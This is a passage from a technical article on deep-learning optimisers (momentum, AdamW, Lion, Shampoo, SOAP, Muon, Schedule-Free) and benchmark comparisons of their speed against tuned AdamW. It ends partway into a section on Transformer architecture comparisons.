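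The variance calculation also stops being valid almost as soon as training starts, because it assumes that weights are independent of the values they multiply, and training makes them dependent. Glorot and Bengio noted this in 2010 and saw the effect in their own networks. With the older initialisation, gradients at first got smaller towards the input, as the theory predicted, but the pattern soon reversed. In the example with a width of 4,096, Adam could move a weight by as much as its typical starting size in 25 steps if the gradient kept the same sign.

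µP goes further because it takes the updates into account. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count it among the evidence that such a theory is emerging, although they also say that people still find training methods largely by trial and error. µP itself depends on trial and error, since it predicts how the learning rate should change with width but not what it should be. In the worked example, the theory supplies the division by 16, but the 0.01 has to come from a search.

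## How the main optimisers compute an update

The learning rate scales each step, and the optimiser determines its direction. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose four weights form a 2 × 2 matrix, and suppose the gradient of the loss for those weights is

G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

If an optimiser subtracts ηD from the weights, where η is the learning rate and D is the step, the layer's output for an input x changes by −ηDx. Multiplying G by the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). A step of D = G therefore changes the output for the first input three times as much as the output for the second. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of G. Every matrix can be factored in this way. In G = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of Σ contains the singular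 values.

### Momentum

Plain gradient descent uses D = G. Its steps are noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. They can also bounce between the sides of a narrow valley in the loss while making little progress along its floor. Momentum reduces both problems by keeping a decaying sum of past gradients, b:

b ← γb + g, then w ← w − ηb.

With γ = 0.9, a gradient that is always 1 builds b up to 10, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 makes b alternate between about 0.53 and −0.53. Momentum stores one extra number per weight and adds one hyperparameter, γ. Nesterov momentum, a variant, steps along g + γb instead. In the example, the first step is still three times as large in one direction as in the other.

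### Adam, AdamW and Lion

A learning rate that suits one weight can be far too high for another with larger gradients. Adam divides by the typical size of each weight's gradients to even this out:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε).

Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam first corrects them by dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. At the first step this gives m = g and v = g², so each entry of D is a gradient entry divided by its absolute value. For the example, D is almost exactly [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), but multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so the step doesn't change the layer's response in the weaker direction.

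Adam does not always lose a direction like this. For the gradient [[2, −1], [1, 2]], its first step would be [[1, −1], [1, 1]], which stretches every input by the same factor.

AdamW adds a separate term, −ηλw, to fix the uneven weight decay described earlier. Lion, which came out of an automated search, saves memory by dropping v and using only signs:

w ← w − η · (sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw), then m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

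Lion's first step in the example is the same as Adam's, apart from weight decay, but the two soon differ. If a weight's gradient is 1 and then −1, Adam's second step is only about 5% of the learning rate (with β₁ = 0.9), because the two gradients nearly cancel in m. Lion's second step is the full learning rate.

Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay also differs, at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. But the shrinkage per step also depends on the learning rate, and at the best rates in the earlier table it is 0.06% for Lion and 0.08% for AdamW.

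### Shampoo and SOAP

Adam scales each weight separately and takes no account of how the gradients of different weights vary together. A full table of those relationships for a layer of 512 by 2,048 weights would have about 1.1 trillion entries. Shampoo makes do with two smaller matrices, one for the rows and one for the columns:

L ← L + GGᵀ, R ← R + GᵀG, then W ← W − η · L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

For the first step of the example, L and R are both [[5, 4], [4, 5]], which stretches the two directions by 9 and 1. Multiplying G on both sides by these matrices, each raised to the power −1/4, divides its singular values by 3 and 1, so both become 1. The step is therefore the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which moves equally in both directions.

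The sums L and R keep growing, so a second identical gradient gives a step only 0.71 times as large. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) note in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that practitioners usually replace the sums with running averages. The matrix roots are also slow to compute, so implementations recompute them only occasionally, and the scaling can be out of date.

SOAP uses Shampoo's matrices only to choose a set of axes. It rotates the gradient onto the main directions of L and R, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. In the example, the rotated gradient is [[3, 0], [0, 1]]. Adam turns this into the identity, and rotating back leaves it unchanged. SOAP can update the axes only occasionally, for example every ten steps, but it updates Adam's averages at every step, so the scaling stays current.

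### Muon

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) kept the equalised step but dropped Shampoo's two matrices. Muon keeps the singular vectors of the momentum matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1. This operation, called orthogonalisation, replaces UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ. In the example, exact orthogonalisation again gives the identity.

Muon and Shampoo compute different updates once there is a history of gradients. Suppose the weaker direction usually has a singular value of 3 but has a value of 1 in the current step. Shampoo with running averages divides by the usual value, so it moves a third as far in that direction as in the other, while Muon without momentum moves equally far in both. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same distinction.

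Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The simplest version, which Bernstein and Newhouse suggested for Shampoo, first divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (√10 in the example). This puts every singular value between 0 and 1. It then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

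If X = UΣVᵀ, the product XXᵀX equals UΣ³Vᵀ, because the inner copies of U and V cancel. Each round therefore leaves U and V unchanged and turns every singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves it towards 1.

Muon uses a polynomial with an additional term, 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵, and runs it five times. Here are both versions on the example:

| Round | Simple version: strong direction | Weak direction | Muon's version: strong direction | Weak direction |
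|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.459 | 0.752 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 1.048 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.682 | 1.041 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 1.134 | 0.682 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.753 | 1.134 |

With Muon's version, the singular values never settle at 1. Its actual step here is about [[0.94, −0.19], [−0.19, 0.94]], which moves further in the direction that was weaker in the gradient. But it raises very small singular values faster, taking 0.001 to 0.47 in five rounds, compared with 0.008 for the simple version.

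Muon's step size also needs adjusting. A 512-by-2,048 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has a typical entry of 1/√2048, or 0.022, while the entries of a typical AdamW step are several times larger. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) added weight decay and multiplied the step by 0.2 × √(longer side), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 for any shape. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 also uses 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18.

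PyTorch's *Muon* offers this factor as an option, but by default it uses the original factor, which is the larger of 1 and the square root of rows divided by columns. For a matrix with 512 rows and 2,048 columns, the default factor is 1 and the optional one is about 9. Two people who both report "Muon with a learning rate of 0.001" may therefore be taking steps of very different sizes.

Muon updates only the weight matrices of hidden layers. Embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), biases and other weights need a second optimiser, usually AdamW, with its own settings. Wen and colleagues improved Muon's results by tuning the learning rates for embeddings and matrices separately.

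### Schedule-Free

Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so someone has to decide in advance when training will end. Schedule-Free averages the weights instead, which smooths out noise in much the same way. It keeps fast-moving weights z and their average x, and calculates the gradient at a point y between them:

y = (1 − β)z + βx
z ← z − η · (gradient at y)
x ← (1 − 1/t)x + (1/t)z.

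Schedule-Free AdamW updates z with the gradient scaled as in Adam. Its first step in the example matches Adam's because the average of one set of weights is that set.

Training calculates gradients at y, but the user tests the network with the weights x. This causes trouble with batch normalisation, because the averages it stores of the layer's values during training come from y and may not suit x. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Schedule-Free AdamW with and without a fix for this, so that name also covers more than one algorithm.

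### What a step costs

The storage figures below are for a layer of 512 by 2,048 weights and exclude the weights themselves. Every method needs a learning rate.

| Optimiser | Numbers stored | Hyperparameters added | First step in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1.0 million | γ | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] |
| AdamW | 2.1 million | β₁, β₂, ε, λ | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
| Lion | 1.0 million | β₁, β₂, λ | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
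| Shampoo | 4.5 million | ε, how often to recompute the roots | Identity |
| SOAP | 11.0 million | AdamW's, and how often to update the axes | Identity |
| Muon | 1.0 million | Momentum, λ, Newton–Schulz settings, scaling rule, and AdamW's for other weights | Roughly the identity |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 2.1 million | AdamW's, with β in place of β₁, but no decay schedule | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |

Shampoo and SOAP use so much memory because one of the square matrices they store has 2,048 rows and columns. Implementations can reduce memory use by splitting large layers into blocks.

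Momentum, AdamW, Lion and Schedule-Free AdamW need only a few operations per weight, while the other three multiply whole matrices. Five rounds of Muon's iteration on this layer take about 12 billion operations, by the formula in *Gram Newton-Schulz*. The forward and backward passes take about 3.3 trillion for a batch of half a million tokens, so Muon adds less than 0.4%. In practice the iteration takes a larger share, 2–17% of total training time according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, depending on the batch size and how the work is divided among processors.

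*Dion* (2025) disputes an estimate by Jordan and colleagues that Muon would add 0.5% to the computation for a model with 405 billion weights. The estimate assumes that processors never duplicate work, but the distributed version of Muon available at the time repeated the orthogonalisation on many of them.

The method in *Gram Newton-Schulz* has since cut the time for orthogonalisation by 40–50% by doing most of the iteration on the smaller square matrix XXᵀ. It is mathematically identical to the standard iteration, but training broke down with the first version because rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic grew with each iteration. Recalculating the square matrix partway through solved this.

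### When one optimiser contains another

Some of these rules are special cases of others. Momentum with γ = 0 is plain gradient descent, and Adam with a very large ε is close to momentum. In the example, Adam's first step with ε = 1,000 and a learning rate of 100 changes the weights by about [[0.200, 0.100], [0.100, 0.200]], almost exactly the same as gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

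*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) argues that, with enough tuning, an optimiser should never do worse than another that it contains. One optimiser contains another if some choice of its hyperparameters brings its updates as close as desired to the other's, whatever gradients came before. A search over all the settings of the more general optimiser therefore also covers everything the special case can do.

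Two earlier studies seemed to contradict this, because Adam had lost to simpler methods. Choi and colleagues reproduced those rankings with as little tuning as in the original studies. When they also tuned settings such as ε and the learning-rate schedule, Adam matched or beat the simpler methods. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. Since a larger ε needs a larger learning rate, they searched over ε and the ratio of the learning rate to ε, which made good combinations easier to find.

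The argument does not establish how much better the general optimiser will be or how many trials it will need. In the same experiments, the choice of optimiser made almost no difference to one image classifier, but Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum on a Transformer.

It also does not apply to AdamW and Muon, since neither contains the other. In the example, the off-diagonal entries of Adam's first step are between half and the full size of the diagonal ones for any ε, whereas exact orthogonalisation makes them zero. Choi and colleagues found no consistent winner even among Adam, NAdam (Adam with Nesterov momentum) and RMSprop (an older relative of Adam), which also do not contain one another.

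### Steepest descent with different measures of size

Bernstein and Newhouse connect the rules in another way. The gradient predicts how the loss will change, but only for small steps, so an optimiser needs some limit on the size of a step. They choose the step Δ that minimises

⟨G, Δ⟩ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²,

where ⟨G, Δ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, ‖Δ‖ is a norm (a measure of size), and λ here sets the penalty for large steps, not weight decay. Different norms give different directions.

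This table scales the three steps from the example to size 1 under three norms. Each entry is the fall in loss that the gradient predicts, per unit of learning rate:

| Step | Size = root of the sum of squares | Size = largest entry | Size = largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | **3.16** | 5 | 3.33 |
| Adam, [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| Muon, [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 2.83 | 4 | **4** |

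Each step is the best possible under one of the norms. Bernstein and Newhouse proved this in general for gradient descent, Adam and Shampoo without their running averages. Muon without momentum takes the same direction as Shampoo, so the result applies to it too. The full solution also shortens the step as the gradient shrinks, while Adam and Muon rely on the learning-rate schedule for this.

Limiting a step's largest singular value, known as its spectral norm, limits how far the step can move a layer's outputs, because the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the step can stretch any input. For a single linear layer with squared error, Bernstein and Newhouse proved an upper bound on the new loss that depends on the step Δ only through ⟨G, Δ⟩ and the squared spectral norm of Δ. Minimising that bound gives the orthogonalised step, though deep networks need a more complicated argument.

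The account also suggests different rules for different layers. Looking up a token's embedding selects one column of a matrix, so Bernstein and Newhouse recommend a norm that measures each column separately. This fits the practice of not using Muon for embeddings, although their norm would not give AdamW, which is used instead.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon with weight decay implicitly limits the spectral norm of the weights. Ignoring the scaling factor, suppose the norm is at most 1/λ, where λ is now the weight decay. In one step, weight decay shrinks the norm to at most (1 − ηλ)/λ and the update adds at most η, so the norm is still at most 1/λ. At a weight decay of 0.1, the limit is 10. The same calculation shows that Lion with weight decay limits the magnitude of each weight.

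None of this predicts which optimiser will train a given network fastest. Adam's 6 and Muon's 4 in the table are not comparable because the two columns measure size differently, and the gradient alone does not determine which measure suits the network. Proofs that Muon's step is optimal need further assumptions. *When Is Muon Optimal?* (2026) examines one such proof, which assumes that random vectors all have exactly the same length, and shows that it can fail if the lengths vary even slightly.

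The exact singular values may not matter much either. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* places Muon in a family of steps UΣᵖVᵀ, where p = 1 gives ordinary momentum and p = 0 gives Muon. In the example, p = ½ would give singular values of 1.73 and 1. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) found that a wide range of powers worked well. It also found that Kaon, a deliberately absurd optimiser that replaces the singular values with random numbers, matched Muon's performance, although Kaon is not steepest descent under any sensible norm.

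Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all take the same step without their running averages, but those averages account for some of the differences in speed. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) compared the optimisers with their averages included in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* and found that SOAP made more progress per step than Muon, even though Muon followed the steepest direction under the spectral norm more accurately. They attribute much of the gap to SOAP's running average of squared gradients, and Muon improved when they added a similar average to it.

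## What comparisons of optimisers have found

Nobody can tell from an update rule how fast it will train a real network, so researchers have run many comparisons. Early comparisons disagreed about Adam. Wilson and colleagues argued in 2017 that networks trained with Adam and similar methods did worse on new data than those trained with plain gradient descent or momentum, even when they fitted the training data better. Choi and colleagues replied in 2019 that Adam matched or beat the simpler methods once they tuned more of its hyperparameters.

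Schmidt and colleagues then compared fifteen optimisers and found that the best one depended on the problem. None of the newer methods consistently beat Adam, and trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. But the eight test problems were small, and researchers have since turned mostly to whether any optimiser trains large language models faster than AdamW.

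### Speedups over a well-tuned AdamW

Researchers proposing new optimisers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines explained many of these figures. Several of the studies had used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3 with a learning rate of 0.0006, and tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser no better than tuned AdamW could therefore seem up to twice as fast when compared with the untuned recipe.

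They therefore tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight, which Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

The researchers tuned the hyperparameters in three phases. In the first, they took one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold, for six combinations of model size and data. In the second phase, they covered six more combinations, with models of up to 520 million weights, and re-tuned only the settings whose best values had changed with size or data. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the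 learning rate. In the third phase, they fitted formulas to the best values and used them to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion weights.

Few comparisons involve this much tuning, but a search that changes one setting at a time can miss settings that only work well together. The threshold of 0.003 is also smaller than the typical difference between seeds that *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured on a model with 300 million weights, so some settings may have been chosen by chance.

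To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and read off how much data AdamW would need to match another optimiser. If SOAP reached a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needed 13 billion, SOAP's speedup would be 1.3. These are the results for models of up to 520 million weights:

| Kind of optimiser | Examples | Speed compared with tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
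| Matrix-based | Muon, SOAP, Kron, Scion | About 1.3 times, never above 1.4 |
| AdamW with less noisy steps | NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum), MARS, Cautious | Faster, but by less than 1.2 times on average |
| AdamW-like with less memory | Lion, Adam-mini | At most 5% slower, sometimes faster |
| Estimates the curvature of the loss | Sophia | No significant speedup |

SOAP's inventors claimed a speedup of 1.4, the closest of the published claims to these measurements, and were among the few who tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's inventors also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than with shuffled data.

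The best matrix-based optimiser depended on the amount of data. Muon was fastest at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to weights, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, SOAP beat Muon on the models with 130 million and 300 million weights, and NAdamW, which is not matrix-based, also beat Muon on the smaller model.

The speedups shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon, SOAP and NAdamW were all only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Their lower loss also no longer improved performance on tasks. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten tasks, Muon 67.0% and NAdamW 66.7%. The speedups are also measured in tokens, not time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which matrix-based steps took up to 10% longer, and a 10% slowdown would cancel a speedup of 1.1. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly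 worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the Chinchilla amount of data.

A speedup of 1.1 is hard to measure. If loss falls with compute to the power −0.05, roughly as it did in the nGPT experiments, 10% more compute lowers a loss of 3 by only about 0.014. Wen and colleagues ran a full search to check the settings they had predicted for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. They report in the paper that the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but the figure in the project's log of training runs, *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, is 0.006. Wen and colleagues describe no such check for Muon, so its settings may have been further from the best, in which case the comparison would understate its lead.

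Comparisons made before the end of training can also rank optimisers wrongly. The loss curves of two optimisers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run. Similarly, a run without weight decay looks better until the learning rate falls, because weight decay raises the loss during most of the run and lowers it at the end.

### Why another benchmark ranked Muon lower

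Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different ranking at almost the same time. They trained about 2,900 models, most with 124 to 720 million weights. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of the gradients to AdamW, was best in most settings. On the largest models, AdEMAMix came first and MARS second, both well ahead of Muon and SOAP.

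The two benchmarks produced conflicting results on whether MARS is better than the matrix-based optimisers. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results cannot contradict its first place.

Wen and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other benchmark used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods designed to reduce noise, such as AdEMAMix and MARS. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batch size grew.

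Differences in learning rate are a better explanation. On models of 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues found that the best rates were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 on their largest models. Semenov and colleagues' results suggest that the lower rates hurt some optimisers more than others. When they tested five learning rates on a small model, SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate they tried, so an even higher one might have suited them better. MARS did about equally well at all five.

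The benchmarks also gave different results for long runs. SOAP's lead over AdamW grew with more data in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, but in Semenov and colleagues' it shrank until AdamW overtook SOAP. Tuning may partly explain the difference, because Wen and colleagues re-tuned the sensitive settings for each amount of data, while Semenov and colleagues tuned most models on shorter runs and reused the settings for longer ones.

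Details outside the update rule also changed how the optimisers ranked. The original Muon applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates, and it did worse than AdamW with the smallest batches. Adding weight decay greatly improved it at all three model sizes tested. For AdamW, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the loss in every run except the longest. Semenov and colleagues also found that AdamW could beat SOAP, although SOAP's inventors had reported the opposite in a similar set-up. Unlike the inventors, Semenov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, used more weight decay and removed an extra penalty from the loss.

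In both benchmarks, Lion and Sophia did not reliably improve on AdamW, and Lion fell further behind as models grew. Schlotthauer and colleagues compared the three optimisers on models with 2.7 billion weights. AdamW gave the best task performance with both architectures they tried. Sophia gave a lower loss when training repeated the same text five times, and training finished soonest with Lion. They ran each combination only once, so small differences between the optimisers may be noise.

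### One setting for nine tasks

These comparisons allow each optimiser to be tuned, which many users lack the resources for. AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by Kasimbeg and colleagues, measures how long an optimiser takes to reach a fixed validation target on each of nine tasks, including language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification. All entries run on the same kind of hardware. In an earlier round, Distributed Shampoo won the contest that allowed some tuning for each task, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the one that allowed none.

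The 2026 results cover only the contest without tuning. Each of the 13 entries had to use the same hyperparameters, apart from batch size, on all nine tasks. A score of 1 would mean an entry was the fastest on every task.

Schedule-Free AdamW won again, with a score of 0.568. It reached six of the nine targets but missed the one for language modelling. An implementation of the same method in another framework reached the language modelling target in a third of the time allowed but missed three targets that the winner had reached.

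An AdEMAMix entry came second with 0.519, but it was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. It phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, and the longest task was planned for about 113,000, so the slow average never had a real effect. Another entry that did use the slow average came twelfth, with 0.246. On language modelling, it was still faster than the second-placed entry, needing 27% of the time allowed instead of 38%, so the result does not contradict Semenov and colleagues.

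The ranking depends heavily on the exact targets, because an entry that narrowly misses one gets no credit for that task. If every target had been 10% easier, the working version of AdEMAMix would have come second instead of twelfth. Muon, which came sixth, would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier. It reached only four of the actual targets, but it reached two of those faster than any other entry.

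Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random settings for each of four optimisers, and compared the best setting for each task with the best single setting for all nine tasks. The score is the time allowed divided by the time needed, averaged over the tasks, with estimated times for some runs that did not finish. DiLoCo runs AdamW for a while, then takes one larger step in the direction the weights have moved overall.

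| Optimiser | Tuned for each task | One setting for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |

Muon was about 30% better than NAdamW with tuning for each task, but slightly worse with a single setting for all tasks. Someone who can tune for one task therefore has a reason to choose Muon over NAdamW, but someone who wants a default for many different tasks has little reason to.

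The search ranges affect these figures. DiLoCo's learning rate varied by a factor of about three, while Muon's main learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 and a multiplier for its matrix updates by a factor of a million. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings did very badly, compared with 71% of Muon's, but a narrower range would probably have reduced Muon's share.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) supports the idea that Muon's performance drops more than AdamW's without tuning. It compared the two on small language and image models. With one randomly chosen setting, Muon's validation results were on average 13.7% worse than its own best, and AdamW's were 7.5% worse than its own.

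Muon may be easier to tune when the task stays the same. Wen and colleagues had to adjust four of AdamW's settings as their language models grew, but only one of Muon's. A company that trains a series of language models can also reuse what it learned from tuning earlier ones.

### Why large models use Muon

Several developers of large language models have switched to Muon despite these modest results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, had reason to expect a large gain, because its researchers had reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K2 used a modified version, MuonClip, which limits the size of attention scores, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. This shows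 that Muon can work at this scale, but not that it was better than AdamW, because there was no AdamW run for comparison.

Muon also needs less memory than AdamW, about 4 terabytes less for a model with a trillion weights, at four bytes per number.

Large batches may be a stronger reason. A company with thousands of processors can split each batch among them, but it must run the steps one after another. With 25 million tokens per batch, training on 3 trillion tokens takes 120,000 steps. With 75 million, it takes 40,000, and three times as many processors could finish in about a third of the time. This helps only if the larger batches do not make the model worse.

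Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested this at Nvidia with mixture-of-experts models. One had 30 billion weights, of which it used 3 billion per token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table shows its scores in percent:

| Test | AdamW, 25 million tokens per batch | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
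| Harder version (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

Muon did better than AdamW on four of the five measures, even with batches three times as large. AdamW became unstable and less efficient as its batches grew. Khona and colleagues suggest that AdamW's average of squared gradients becomes a poor guide to step size when there is little noise, but they did not test this explanation.

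On a larger model, with 72 billion weights, Muon scored higher than AdamW on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The Muon run used batches twice as large, after starting with smaller ones, so the optimiser was not the only difference between the runs.

Khona and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both optimisers instead of tuning each separately, after scaling Muon's steps to the typical size of AdamW's. The comparison was unfair if that rate suited one optimiser better. The recipe probably did not favour Muon, because it came from an earlier model trained with AdamW.

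SOAP reached a slightly lower loss than Muon in these experiments, but only after a modification. The standard version updates its axes every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient when it does so. With large batches, this caused training to diverge for a model with 8 billion weights. Updating the axes at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem but took more computation. SOAP also needs far more memory than Muon, which may be why developers have preferred Muon.

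Other tests on models above 1.2 billion weights also favour Muon, at least per step. In *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026), Muon beat AdamW on language models with 1.4 and 6.4 billion weights. But AdamW's learning rate was chosen from only three values, tested on a model with 286 million weights, so the size of the gap means little. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the two on models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights that generate images by gradually removing noise. Muon had a lower loss at every size after the same number of steps, and it improved a measure of image quality by 13–19%.

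AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time than Muon at all four sizes because Muon's steps took longer, although Muon ended with a lower loss. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon did better in every main comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language at equal training time. That experiment used Muon's basic code, and the optimiser took up more than half of the training time.

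Batch size explains part of this, because Muon takes the same time to orthogonalise a matrix whatever the batch size. For the layer of 512 by 2,048 weights discussed earlier, orthogonalisation adds less than 0.4% to the computation with half a million tokens per batch, but about 23% with 8,000. Small experiments with small batches can therefore make Muon look much slower than it would be in a large training run.

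### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

Muon beat AdamW in almost every comparison that used equal amounts of data. The main exceptions were Semenov and colleagues' long runs with very small batches. The studies also agree that tuning can matter more than the choice of optimiser. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, tuning AdamW's learning rate gained up to a factor of two, more than any optimiser gained over a tuned AdamW. In one of their experiments, doubling SOAP's learning rate removed its lead over MARS.

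Studies disagree about how these optimisers perform on larger models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same model shapes as Wen and colleagues but found a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). They tuned each optimiser on the smallest model and adjusted the settings for larger ones with µP, a set of rules for carrying settings over to wider networks.

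Adjusting weight decay was also important. Qiu and colleagues found that the learning rate times the weight-decay setting should fall in proportion to 1/width for every optimiser they tested. With AdamW this happens automatically, because µP lowers the learning rate in that proportion. Muon's learning rate for hidden layers stays the same under µP, so the weight-decay setting has to fall. When they instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay as they would for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion weights dropped from 1.4 times to less than 1.1 times.

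This may explain Wen and colleagues' low figure, since they kept Muon's weight decay fixed as the models grew. But they also re-tuned its learning rate at several sizes, which would have corrected part of the problem. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay on their larger models and found no improvement for any optimiser, including AdamW, so a badly tuned baseline probably does not explain their result. Their speedup does not count the optimiser's own computation, and their batches were small, at about 130,000 tokens. They expect larger batches to help Muon more.

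*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also found a steady gain from Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a given loss, and loss fell with compute at almost the same rate for both. The estimated range of 1.49 to 1.63 accounts for uncertainty in fitting the curves, but not for the chance that one optimiser was better tuned.

Comparisons can overstate the benefit of even the weight-decay adjustment. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compared Muon with constant and with scaled weight decay. With shared settings, scaling seemed to give a 1.52× speedup. Most of that speedup disappeared when both versions were tuned, but the rest grew with model size. The best settings also changed with model size at different rates for the two versions, so baseline settings tuned on a small model would suit larger models less and less well.

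None of these studies has tuned Muon and AdamW separately on a language model as large as 7 billion weights. Doing so would directly test whether Muon's speedup holds at that size, because Wen and colleagues predict that Muon will be slightly behind AdamW there, whereas a steady speedup of 1.4 would put it clearly ahead. With the Chinchilla amount of data, each run would take about 34 times as much compute as one at 1.2 billion weights.

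## What comparisons of architectures have found

People can often use a new optimiser as it is, but they usually have to reimplement a new architecture in their own code, so a poor result may come from the design or from the reimplementation. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase at Google and found that most brought no meaningful benefit. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent found the same for newer changes and larger models. But one of the designs that failed badly in their tests has worked for three other groups.

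### Forty changes in one codebase

The baseline of Narang and colleagues was a pre-norm Transformer with 223 million weights. They trained each version for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of text, and ran five shorter runs of each to measure the noise. They then fine-tuned it on three language tasks, and separately trained a copy to translate English into German. Where possible, they matched either the number of weights or the amount of computation. These are some of the results:

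| Version | Weights | Steps per second | Loss | SuperGLUE | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 million | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1,100 million | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
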